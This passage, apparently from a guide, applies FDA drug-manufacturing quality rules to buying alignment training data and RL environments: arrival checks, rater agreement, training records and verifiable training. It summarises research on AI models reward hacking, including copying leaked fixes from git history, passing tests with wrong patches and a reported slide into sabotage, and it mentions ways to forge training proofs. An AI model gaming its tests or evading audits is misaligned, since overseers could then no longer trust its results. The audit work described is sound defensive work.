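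The clauses on modification also have a gap. They require a new assessment when the supplier substantially modifies the system, but they define a substantial modification as a change made after delivery. Most of the changes that matter in alignment training come earlier. Quillon could replace its nurses, rewrite its filter and retrain the reward model before delivery without needing a new assessment. A buyer using the template would need to start change control on the day training begins and reserve the release decision for its own staff.

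## How should bought data and training environments be checked on arrival?

A quality agreement can name who checks each delivery, but that person still needs to know what to test. Federal regulation 21 CFR 211.84, *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures* (eCFR), sets the minimum for ingredients in American drugs. The manufacturer must keep every lot (a quantity of material handled together) out of use until its quality unit releases it. Staff take representative samples from each shipment, and the supplier's record helps determine how many. They run at least one test to check that the ingredient is what the label says, then test it against written specifications for purity, strength and quality.

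The manufacturer can skip the specification tests if the supplier provides a certificate of analysis, which reports the supplier's own test results. But the manufacturer must still do a specific identity test on every lot, and it must show that the supplier's results are reliable by validating them "at appropriate intervals".

### Why drug makers test for identity

Glycerin is a sweet, syrupy liquid used in cough medicines. Diethylene glycol (DEG) is an industrial solvent that is also sweet and syrupy, but it costs less and destroys the kidneys. In 2006 a government laboratory in Panama made cold medicine from barrels labelled as glycerin that contained DEG, and at least 100 people died. The barrels had passed from a Chinese factory through three trading companies with a certificate of purity, and none of those companies had tested the contents. In 2025 at least 20 young children died in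 the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh after taking cough syrup that contained DEG.

FDA's *Woodbine Products Company Inc* (2026), a July warning letter, faults an Ohio drug maker for inadequate identity testing of glycerin, propylene glycol and ethanol. Woodbine replied that it had tested stored samples from nine lots of propylene glycol but had no samples left from three others. FDA called the reply inadequate, partly because the company had not assessed the effect on products already on the market. If no sample of a high-risk ingredient remains, FDA wants the company to test the finished drugs made from it.

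An identity test must also be able to detect the likely substitute. FDA's *Kath Khemicals LLC* (2025) describes a company whose identity test for glycerin did not check for DEG. Two months later, FDA's *CDL Services Inc dba Technichem* (2025) cited another company for inadequate testing of glycerin and propylene glycol.

### Receiving a lot of training data

Suppose Quillon, the invented vendor from the worked example, sends Fernhill its first 12,000 comparisons of medical answers. Fernhill quarantines them as one lot and starts with mechanical checks. It checks whether the file matches the hash on the delivery note, whether each comparison has a rater, a date and a version of the rating instructions, and whether the questions are about symptoms and medicines. These checks would catch a wrong file or a lot meant for another customer, but not a careless rating.

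Fernhill then looks for duplicates. A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near copies by comparing short runs of words. If 900 of the questions are the same except for the name of the drug, Fernhill has much less variety than it paid for, and training will give that one question too much weight. Fernhill should also compare the lot with its private test questions. If a test question appears in the training data, a good answer to it no longer shows that the model can answer questions it hasn't seen.

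Next, Fernhill's clinicians read a random sample of 300 comparisons and find no defects. If 1% of the lot were defective, the chance of drawing 300 good items would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Fernhill can therefore be 95% confident that the defect rate is no more than about 1%. For any sample with no defects, dividing 3 by the number of items sampled gives approximately this upper limit.

A rate of 1% would still mean 120 bad comparisons in the lot. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare faults. If someone had tampered with 12 of the 12,000 comparisons, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74% of the time.

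The average can also hide a bad part of the lot. When drug makers need samples from the top, middle and bottom of a container, the regulation forbids them to mix those samples before testing. Fernhill has a similar reason to keep topics apart. If 5% of its questions concern emergencies, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them, and finding no defects in those 15 would only show that the defect rate for emergencies is below about 18%. Fernhill would do better to draw a separate, larger sample of emergency questions, and a small sample of each nurse's work.

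### Do the raters agree?

Clinicians can recognize a wrong dose, but it is harder to say which of two kindly worded replies is better. For such judgements, the buyer can have two raters judge the same items and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who flip coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

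kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two nurses agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had two AI models judge whether the same software fixes were wrong. They agreed on 79%, which gave a similar kappa of 0.58.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Suppose two raters each check the same 200 replies for harmful advice, and each flags ten, with no overlap. They agree on 180 replies, or 90%. But two raters who each flagged 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa is slightly below zero. A vendor could truthfully report 90% agreement between raters who never flagged the same reply.

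A high kappa doesn't show that the ratings are right, because raters will also agree with each other if they all follow the same bad instruction or paste every question into the same chatbot.

### Undeclared AI work

Some raters do use chatbots. In September, the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had been fired for this (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). One contractor said people use AI "all the time" and that it is the quickest way to get fired. Another admitted doing it and showed Cox a termination letter about the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

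They are hard to catch. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detection tools because they "are not reliable". Reviewers look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The document also tells them not to explain their suspicions, since a contractor who knows the signs can hide them more easily.

A buyer could also put the same questions to several popular chatbots and look for submitted answers that are unusually similar to theirs. It could call a few writers and ask them to explain their answers. Neither method proves anything about a single answer, but both could show which lots need a closer look. The agreement should specify whether raters may use AI and require them to declare any use. A buyer might accept AI-written drafts for some work, but if it pays for nurses' judgement and unknowingly gets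 a chatbot's, its model will learn the chatbot's preferences.

Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Hidden control questions can catch such raters. Suppose Fernhill mixes in 20 pairs in which one answer is clearly better. A nurse who chooses at random will get about ten right and has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more. One who always picks the worse answer will get none. Control questions won't catch a nurse who asks a chatbot, because the chatbot will get the easy pairs right too.

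After several good lots, Fernhill could begin to rely on Quillon's own report, much as a drug maker relies on a certificate of analysis. The report would list the duplicates removed, kappa for each topic, scores on the control questions, and any AI tools used. Fernhill would still run its mechanical checks on every lot. Every few months, it would repeat Quillon's measurements on a sample and return to full testing if its results differed much from Quillon's. It would also keep an untouched copy of each lot to retest if the model later behaved badly.

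### Can a model earn the reward without doing the task?

An RL environment is software, so the buyer can test it before any training. The easiest test is to do nothing and check the score. The bank's outbox grader, for instance, would give full marks to a blank reply, a fault that a tester could find in a minute.

*CodeMidas* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure for coding tasks. Its developers run each task in six fresh containers, which are clean, isolated copies of the software. The tests must fail in the two containers that hold the unfinished code and pass in the four that hold the reference solution. Repeating the runs exposes graders that give different results for the same work. An AI agent then tries to recover the solution without doing the programming. The developers also look for tasks where the tests disagree with a separate assessment of the solution, and tasks that a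 screening model always passes or always fails.

The bank could adapt this for its mock office. It would write several episodes that should fail, in which the model sends the scam email, saves it as a draft, returns a blank reply, or says "I can't help with that" and then helps. It would also write some that should pass, such as one in which the model refuses and offers to explain the warning signs. The bank would run each episode several times, then ask an AI agent to find another way to help the scammer and still score 1.

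Coding environments often contain the answers to their own tasks. Many tasks start with a real project as it stood just before someone fixed a bug, but Git, the usual software for tracking versions, can still hold the later fix. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that resetting the project to an earlier version or deleting a branch does not erase the later versions, which remain until someone clears them out. A model can then find the fix and copy it.

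*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that a model retrieved the fix for one task from the git history and copied the missing code for others from a folder of build files or a second copy of the source. The developers removed all of these, along with installed copies of the projects, and protected the test files so that the model couldn't alter them. Answers may also be online. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. A buyer should therefore test an environment with the same internet access the model will have in training.

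### What published audits have found

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026 (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026). Its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), lists about 3,000 software engineering tasks among the environments Xiaomi released with the models. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) wrote that two thirds of Xiaomi's released environments had leaks in their git logs. The figure seems to come from the model evaluation company Vals AI, since CMLKevin and Sun link to its blog post on reward hacking in MiMo.

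*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure: 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, or 19%, still had the finished code on the project's main branch, where a model could copy it. The counts may differ because a git log can also reveal a fix stored outside that branch. The paper also reports 60 environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) notes that Xiaomi checked whether tests matched their instructions, whether rewards stayed the same on repeated runs, and whether graders passed wrong answers or failed right ones. An environment that leaks the fix can still pass all of these checks, because a copied fix is correct and the grader should pass it.

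Rajan looked for the opposite fault, in which the grader accepts wrong work. An AI model tried to write patches (code changes) that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Rajan ran each patch that passed alongside the real fix to see whether they behaved differently. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, the tests for 11 of 49 tasks accepted a wrong one. One wrong patch applied security settings only when given the exact file names used in the test.

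The share rose from 22% to 58% with a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks came from only two software projects, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for coding environments in general. But the increase shows that an environment can pass inspection one year and fail the next even if its code hasn't changed. Buyers should set a retest date and bring it forward when they start training a more capable model.

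Wrong answers of this kind have already reached training data. Rajan examined 873 solutions from the data used to train an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. The share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% across different AI reviews, and no human checked the labels.

Audits can also raise false alarms. When the attacker could not see the real fix, 31% of the exploits it reported were actually that fix. Repairs are unreliable too. Of the new tests an AI model wrote to block wrong patches, 62% also rejected the correct one. Rajan therefore recommends running the code to settle questions wherever possible. This is harder in alignment training, because a program can check whether an email was sent but not whether a reply to a frightened patient was honest and kind.

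Finding faults can be cheap. The AI calls for Rajan's checks on SWE-bench Verified cost $14.36, far less than the $200 or more that a buyer might pay for one task. Fixing faults takes more work. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours on 731 tasks and repaired or retired 480 of them. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found 23 that still accepted wrong patches. By contrast, an AI attacker failed to cheat on any of 61 tasks in a science benchmark. Because results vary this much, a buyer can't assume that environments from different vendors, or even two products from the same vendor, have the same fault rate.

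Models trained in leaky environments may also keep looking for leaked answers afterward. Gui gave coding models hard tasks after removing every trace of the answers, and nearly all the models still searched for them. Gui argues that they learned to do this in training environments where it had worked. The experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm that explanation.

Researchers disagree about how far the damage spreads. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat in coding environments also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a UK AI Security Institute team found some of the same effect in open models. But *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* also reports its own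 experiments, in which models learned to cheat without becoming more broadly misaligned. The cheating alone is enough reason for a buyer to reject an environment that allows it.

### No identity test for good behaviour

The test for glycerin works because chemists know which molecule they want and which poison to look for, and diethylene glycol (DEG) is poisonous in any cough syrup. The effect of training data, however, depends on the model, the rest of the data and the training settings. A thousand examples of cautious refusals might improve a model that complies with harmful requests but make an overcautious one useless. Reading the data may not reveal the problem, since harmless-looking data can carry harmful traits from the model that generated it.

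Arrival checks can therefore show that a delivered lot is bad, but not that it will produce good behaviour. Fernhill's ratings could be free of duplicates, written entirely by nurses and highly consistent, and still teach the model to soothe people who need an ambulance. An ablation, which compares models trained with and without the new lot, would be a better test of the lot's effect on behaviour, but if Fernhill ran it on a small model to save money, the result might not hold for a larger one.

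Fernhill can at least concentrate its checks on the riskiest data, as FDA does when it requires extra tests for glycerin and other high-risk ingredients. It could have a second clinician read every comparison about chest pain, overdose or suicide, and only a sample of those about hay fever.

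## What does a batch record prove, and can a training run have one?

Ratings that pass every arrival check can still go missing, end up in the wrong run, or train the wrong version of a model. Drug makers have a similar problem once ingredients leave the warehouse, which they control with two documents. The master record is the approved recipe for a product, and the batch record is the history of one batch made from that recipe.

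### The recipe and the history

The eCFR's *Master production and control records* requires one person to prepare, date and sign the master record, which is the recipe for the product, and a second person to check and sign it independently. The record lists every component with its weight or measure and gives complete instructions for making and testing the product. It also gives the theoretical yield, which is the amount the ingredients should produce if nothing is lost, and the upper and lower limits beyond which the company must investigate.

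Each batch record begins with a checked and signed copy of the master record. eCFR's *Batch production and control records* requires the company to document every significant step, including the date, the equipment, the specific lot of each component, the amounts, the test results and the actual yield. The record also names the people who performed each step and those who supervised or checked it.

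When a worker adds an ingredient by hand, a second person must verify it. When a machine adds it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sampling and testing of in-process materials and drug products* (2021) requires only one person to verify it. Most of a training run is automated, so a vendor following this rule wouldn't need two engineers at every step, but someone would still have to check what the software did.

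Comparing actual with theoretical yield is a simple way to find errors. Suppose a company has 100 kilograms of powder for tablets that weigh half a gram each, so the theoretical yield is 200,000 tablets. If it gets 194,000, the yield is 97%, and the missing 3% may be dust and spillage. A yield of 103% would be more worrying, because the tablets might be underweight or contain powder from another batch.

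The quality unit must review and approve all these records before it releases the batch. eCFR's *Production record review* requires the company to thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already gone out. The investigation must also cover other batches and products that may have the same fault.

A complete batch record is therefore good evidence that named people followed an approved recipe and that others checked their work. The record still depends on what those people wrote down. A contractor can leave something out, as in FDA's reclaimed-powder example, and some companies have falsified records.

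### ALCOA applied to one entry

FDA usually judges a record by the ALCOA criteria. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains that data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate.

Suppose a Quillon engineer tuning Fernhill's model writes in the log, "Run unstable, lowered LR." LR is the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. A better entry would be, "14 October, 15:42 UTC. Dana Reyes lowered the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00001 after update 120, because answers were getting longer but no better. Change request 31."

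This entry is attributable if Reyes made the change from her own account. If the whole team shared a login, Fernhill would know only that somebody at Quillon made the change. The entry is legible if a stranger could understand it in two years. An entry that said only "see chat" would fail that test once the chat was gone. The entry is contemporaneous if it was written at 15:42 on the 14th, rather than on Friday afternoon, when Reyes tidied up her notes. The original is the log file that the training program wrote, not a slide summarizing the run.

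Accuracy is harder to judge from the entry alone. Reyes may have typed 0.00001 while another settings file overrode her change, in which case her honest entry describes a change that never took effect. The training program should therefore record the learning rate it used at each update, so that Quillon can compare it with the rate Reyes intended.

FDA also wants companies to keep metadata, the context needed to understand a number. For example, 23 is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". A safety score of 0.91 would similarly need the name and version of the test, the checkpoint, the sampling settings and the date. Every change or deletion should be recorded in an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped record that the computer generates automatically.

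Even when a company has a sound scientific reason to disregard a test result, the full batch record must include the original result and the investigation that justified disregarding it. If Quillon reruns a safety test because the first run used the wrong prompt format, Fernhill should get both scores and the explanation.

### What the training record would contain

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes something close to a batch record. It lists claims that a trainer should attach to a model: the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the main settings and random seeds, the type of hardware, the start and end times, and checksums of the logs and outputs. This list covers most of the computation, but the drug rules would also require a record of people's actions, especially any changes they made by intervening.

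For Fernhill and Quillon, the master record would be the approved plan for the run. The training record would start with a signed copy of that plan, followed by the items below.

| Stage | What Quillon records | What Fernhill could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Hash of the checkpoint it loaded | A different version under the same name |
| Data | Hash of each lot, an ID for every pair, and the filter version | Ratings from another project |
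| Code | Exact version of the training code and its software libraries | An unapproved bug fix |
| Settings | Learning rate, number of passes through the data, and pairs per update | A departure from the plan |
| Random seed | The seed for this run and for every other attempt | A lucky result chosen from many attempts |
| Grader | Hash of the reward model and version of the rating instructions | Scores from two graders mixed together |
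| Hardware | Type and number of processors, and driver versions | A reason why a repeat run differs |
| Interventions | Who changed what, when, why and with whose approval | An unexplained restart |
| Checkpoints | Hash and time of each one, including those discarded | A finished model with no link to the run |
| Tests | Every result, including failures | A report containing only the best scores |
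| Release | The person who approved the model, and the hash of what he or she approved | A last-minute swap |

The random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the order of the data. If Quillon trains with 20 seeds and returns the best model, Fernhill needs to know about the other 19, just as it needs the results for every checkpoint.

Drug makers also test materials partway through production, for example at the end of a significant phase, and quarantine what fails. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the limits for these tests should come from the average and variation of earlier acceptable batches where possible. Fernhill could test the reward model before Quillon tunes anything against it. If the reward models from five earlier runs agreed with clinicians on 84 to 88% of emergency questions, work should stop when a new one agrees on only 71%, even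 if nobody yet knows why agreement fell.

Quillon also has to make the record hard to rewrite. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger in which each entry contains the step number, the IDs of the documents in that step, the test results and a fingerprint of the updated weights. The training program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. If someone later alters entry 40, the hashes from entry 40 onwards no longer match.

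A vendor could still rewrite the whole chain from the beginning, so Quillon should send Fernhill the latest hash every hour during the run. The hash reveals nothing useful about Quillon's methods, but once Fernhill has it, Quillon can't change the earlier entries without Fernhill noticing.

### Fifty missing pairs

The training equivalent of yield is a count of where the data went. Suppose Fernhill receives 10,000 preference pairs from Quillon's nurses. Its data team rejects 350 and holds back 200 for a second clinician to read. Quillon's log shows it trained on 9,400.

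9,400 + 350 + 200 = 9,950

Fernhill's quality unit doesn't release the model because 50 of the 10,000 pairs are missing without explanation. If 500 of the pairs concern emergencies and all 50 missing pairs are among them, the model has lost a tenth of its emergency training. If the 50 were a random selection, losing them would hardly matter, since they are only half a percent of the total.

Because every pair has an ID, Fernhill can compare the lists and see that the missing 50 are the last in the file. Fernhill had sent 9,450 pairs to training, and Quillon's program uses 100 at a time. The program was set to discard an incomplete final group, so it used 94 full groups, or 9,400 pairs, and dropped the rest. This setting is common and usually does little harm because the program shuffles the data first, but an engineer had turned shuffling off to make the run easier to repeat. The file was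 in date order, so the missing pairs came from the last day, when the nurses were rating answers about overdoses.

Under the drug rule, Quillon would also have to look for the same setting in its other runs, including those for other customers. Fernhill would have to decide whether to train on the missing pairs or to release the model without them and write down why.

Comparing IDs is also safer than comparing totals, because two errors can cancel out in a total. If Quillon had lost these 50 pairs and accidentally added 50 from another project, the totals would still have matched.

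Fernhill can also check the number of updates. Two passes through 94 groups should produce 188 updates. If the log shows 190, there may be an innocent reason, such as a crash after which the program repeated two updates. Or someone may have trained the model on two groups of data that aren't in the record.

With an RL environment, the parties would count attempts instead of pairs. Suppose a model makes 8,000 attempts and the grader scores only 7,600, because the program discarded the 400 that ran out of time. If attempts usually run out of time when the model has started doing something it shouldn't, training will never penalize that behaviour.

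### Signing the record

So far, Fernhill is relying on Quillon's own account. Digital signatures can at least show who gave that account and whether anyone has changed it since. In the system Tan and colleagues propose, the trainer writes its claims in a standard format called in-toto, ties them to the hash of the model file, and signs them with a service called Sigstore. The buyer recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

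The model would also come with an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of its parts. The buyer's program reads all this and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. If a checkpoint arrives unsigned and in a file format that can run hidden code when opened, the program quarantines it and lists what is missing.

Tan and colleagues describe how they would test this system but report no results yet. Hashing and signing take very little computing compared with training, so the main expense is probably staff time for setting up the system and dealing with quarantined models. The method assumes that the vendor has kept its signing key safe and that its claims were true when it signed them, because a signature on a false record is still valid. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that a subtle backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, could get past all these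 checks.

### Repeating part of the training

A buyer can check whether a record is true by redoing some of the work. Proof-of-learning, which researchers introduced in 2021, is based on this idea. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and declares which data it used between them. The verifier picks a few of these intervals, retrains each from its starting checkpoint with the declared data, and sees whether it arrives at the next checkpoint.

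Faithfully repeating a training run can still produce slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept a near match, and attackers soon learned to exploit this. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes several of their methods. An attacker can pick supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or invent data that pushes the weights in the desired direction. Attackers can also join the first half of one run to the second half of another and fill the gap with made-up checkpoints.

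Choi and colleagues designed a successor called proof-of-training-data. The trainer first hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to generate the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one character of the data would scramble the order, so a dishonest trainer can't tailor the data to fit the weights. In fine-tuning, the starting weights come from the base model, so the seed would protect only the order.

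The verifier then looks for traces of the declared data. Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. If a checkpoint does no better on the data supposedly used just before it, the verifier repeats that stretch of training.

The checks other than retraining added 1.3% to the computation used for training. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. The verifier has to see the data, weights and code, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. The method can miss a modest amount of secret data added in a few places, which may be enough to plant a backdoor. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which rules out a good deal of alignment training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so nobody can hash that data in advance.

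*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, and adds them to a signed chain. The software also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data and training code produced the new weights. The buyer can check the resulting certificate without repeating the run. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system detected both secretly added and omitted data, and it caught nearly every attack large enough to be a plausible poisoning attempt.

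Repeating 1% of updates works well on a long run if a cheat alters many of them. With 300 altered updates, the chance of repeating at least one is about 95%, by the same arithmetic as for Fernhill's sample of 300 comparisons. With only ten, it is under 10%. Fernhill's whole run has 188 updates, so there is a 15% chance that the software would repeat none of them.

Fernhill should therefore ask for a much higher rate. It could even have all 188 repeated, which would roughly double the computing needed for a short job but leave no unchecked part of the run where a cheat could hide an altered update.

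The practical version of the system also relies on a deliberately obscured program that runs on the trainer's machines and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that a dishonest trainer can't alter this program or copy its behaviour. A determined vendor with full control of the computer might be able to do either, so Fernhill would be safer repeating the updates on its own machines or having an independent auditor repeat them.

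### Why two identical runs can differ

Repeating a run is a much stronger check if an honest repeat gives exactly the same weights. Ordinary training software doesn't guarantee this, even with the same data, code and seed, because computers round numbers as they add them.

A calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs divide it differently, so their rounded totals can differ slightly. Each discrepancy carries over into the next update. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) note in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that the resulting models can be equally accurate on average and still give very different answers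 to particular questions.

Most training software has a deterministic mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine, but this isn't enough for an auditor with a different GPU. In the system that Srivastava and colleagues built, the trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds them away, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU would round it up and another down, the trainer logs the direction it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

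The trainer and auditor each hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes, in pairs and then pairs of pairs, into one final hash. If the two final hashes match, the runs were identical. If not, the parties work back through the hashes to find the first update where the runs differed, halving the possibilities each time. For Fernhill's 188 updates, this would take at most eight comparisons. A judge could then rerun the disputed update and decide who was right.

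Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches across three types of Nvidia GPU, for GPT-2 and for an image model with 23 million parameters. They estimate that comparing full weights at every step, as in proof-of-learning, would take more than 140 times as much storage as their method. But their method requires the auditor to pay for a complete second run and the trainer to share the data, settings and logs.

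In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended exact repetition to a larger language model, with 1.6 billion parameters. Their training software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, so an auditor can repeat any step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get the same result down to the last bit. Since no volunteer could afford to repeat the whole run, they published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps so that many people could each check a part. Fixing the order of the sums makes training slower because it prevents each machine from using its fastest method.

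Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model writes answers during training, and those have to be identical too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a model's answers can vary with the type and number of GPUs and even with how many requests the computer processes together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), software that stops the number of requests from affecting the answers initially had an overhead of about 61.5%. A team working on a program called SGLang cut this to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

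Exact repetition is therefore realistic for a job like Fernhill's, especially if Quillon uses deterministic software and the auditor rents the same type of GPU. It is less certain for the largest models, which train on thousands of processors. It would also fail in an environment that depends on the outside world. If the model used a live website during training and the page has since changed, the auditor can't recreate that attempt unless Quillon saved a copy.

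### Proof without seeing the data

Some vendors won't want to show an auditor their data or code. A zero-knowledge proof could let Quillon convince Fernhill that it did a calculation correctly without revealing what went into it. Quillon first publishes a commitment to its data and weights, a fingerprint that it can't later match to different data or weights. It then expresses each training update as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that its hidden numbers satisfy all of them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the trainer make the commitment before training starts, so it can't choose convenient data afterwards.

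Such a proof is quick for anyone to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that one system needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single LoRA update on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the update itself. At that rate, Quillon would need 6 to 13 hours for its 188 updates, or more if its groups of 100 pairs contain more text than the system handled in one update. Another system takes 17 to 31 seconds per update, though its developers did not report the size of the model. Because these proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and not on anyone's honesty, they may already be worth the wait for a short, high-stakes job.

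Buyers could also ask for a narrower proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the trainer proves that a model came from a committed dataset, and auditors can later ask questions about that dataset without seeing it. Fernhill might ask how many of the ratings came from registered nurses. The answer would be accurate only if Quillon had recorded each rater's qualifications correctly.

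*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a particular checkpoint gets a claimed score on texts the auditor supplies, and leaves out the training steps. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took, and Xia and colleagues put it at 131 seconds for one short text and a model with 13 billion parameters. Fernhill would learn that the score was real, but nothing about how the model reached it.

For alignment training, the grader matters as much as the updates. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a score came from the declared version of a reward model. Each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Proving 10,000 scores one after another would take nearly six days even at the fastest rate, so a buyer would probably wait until the vendor had committed to all the scores, then ask for proofs of a random sample.

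Liao and colleagues also took an ordinary proof that a model had calculated a score and changed the accompanying information, such as which request the score belonged to. The proof remained valid because it covered only the arithmetic. Their own system rejected the same substitutions. But they don't claim to prove that the reward model is unbiased or well trained, so one that gives soothing answers higher scores would pass.

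### Trusting the chip

Hardware attestation is faster than a zero-knowledge proof. Some processors have a protected area called a trusted execution environment. When a program starts there, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Fernhill checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the training program it approved. If the approved program also hashes its data and the finished model, Fernhill can link the program, the data and the model.

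The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected area. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the secret key from even one GPU can destroy the whole guarantee. They also say protected mode slows Nvidia's H100 chips, but don't say by how much.

Attestation shows which program ran, but that program may still have trained the model badly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that secure hardware might one day verify that a developer trained a model to follow a particular written constitution. How to do this in practice is an open problem, and verifying a model's goals is even harder, partly because a model may not have precisely defined goals.

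For Fernhill, repeating the whole run is probably the best value. The job is short, Fernhill already has the data, and an independent auditor could hold Quillon's code if Quillon doesn't want its customer to see it. A developer buying months of reinforcement learning would find this too expensive, and would do better with a signed record, hashes sent during the run, and repeats of randomly chosen updates.

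### A true record of a bad recipe

Suppose Fernhill does all this. It accounts for every pair, the signatures are valid, and the auditor repeats all 188 updates and gets identical weights, but the model still tells a user with chest pain to lie down and try to relax.

The cause is a rule on the third page of the nurses' rating instructions to prefer answers that "leave the user feeling calm". Fernhill's clinicians helped write the rule, and its quality unit approved it. The nurses followed it, the reward model learned it, and the tuning worked as planned. Checking signatures or proofs could not have revealed the problem, because Quillon did exactly what the record shows. Drug makers use a separate procedure, process validation, to show that a recipe works before they rely on it.

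The record does let Fernhill trace the fault. Fernhill can use the version number of the instructions to identify the 9,400 pairs that the nurses rated under them, the reward model trained on those pairs, and every other checkpoint that Quillon tuned with that reward model. Without the record, Fernhill would know that the model was dangerous but would have to guess where the problem began and which other models had it.

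## What should happen when a training run goes wrong?

Ideally, Fernhill would find the bad advice about chest pain in its own tests, before any patient reads it. Suppose Fernhill requires the model to recommend urgent care in at least 95% of answers to 400 unseen emergency questions, and Quillon's checkpoint does so in only 91%. A drug maker would call this an out-of-specification result. A deviation is a departure from an approved instruction, such as training with the wrong grader. It can happen even when every test passes.

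In both cases a drug maker must record what happened and look for the cause. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) sets out the procedure for failed tests. The company must investigate even if it rejects the batch immediately, because other batches may have the same fault.

### Is the test wrong, or the product?

The investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the prepared sample so that colleagues can test their theories on the same material. A supervisor then reviews the method with the analyst and examines the raw data, calculations, instruments and chemical standards, without assuming a cause. If a contract laboratory finds no clear error of its own, it sends its data and findings to the manufacturer's quality unit, which starts a wider investigation.

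Fernhill has an easier job in one respect, because a checkpoint doesn't spoil or run out. Its test team confirms the model's hash, the prompt format, the sampling settings and the grader version, and reads the 36 answers that failed. It also runs the test on the reference model both companies know. If that model gets its usual score, the test is probably working.

Chance could also explain the result. BioPharm International gives 5% as a plausible share of drug lots and tests that fall outside the limits even when the product meets its specification. But here, a model that truly succeeded 95% of the time would score 91% or lower in fewer than one test in a thousand.

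The quality unit leads the wider investigation and brings in every site that might be involved, including contractors. It reviews the production records, checks whether the problem has occurred before, and writes down the probable cause and the repairs. In Fernhill's case, the unit follows the records to the rule about leaving users calm.

Then the quality unit decides what to do with the batch. If the investigation confirms the failing result, the company should reject the batch. If the investigation clearly identifies a laboratory error, the quality unit uses the retest result in place of the failing one. If the investigation does neither, the failing result still counts in the decision.

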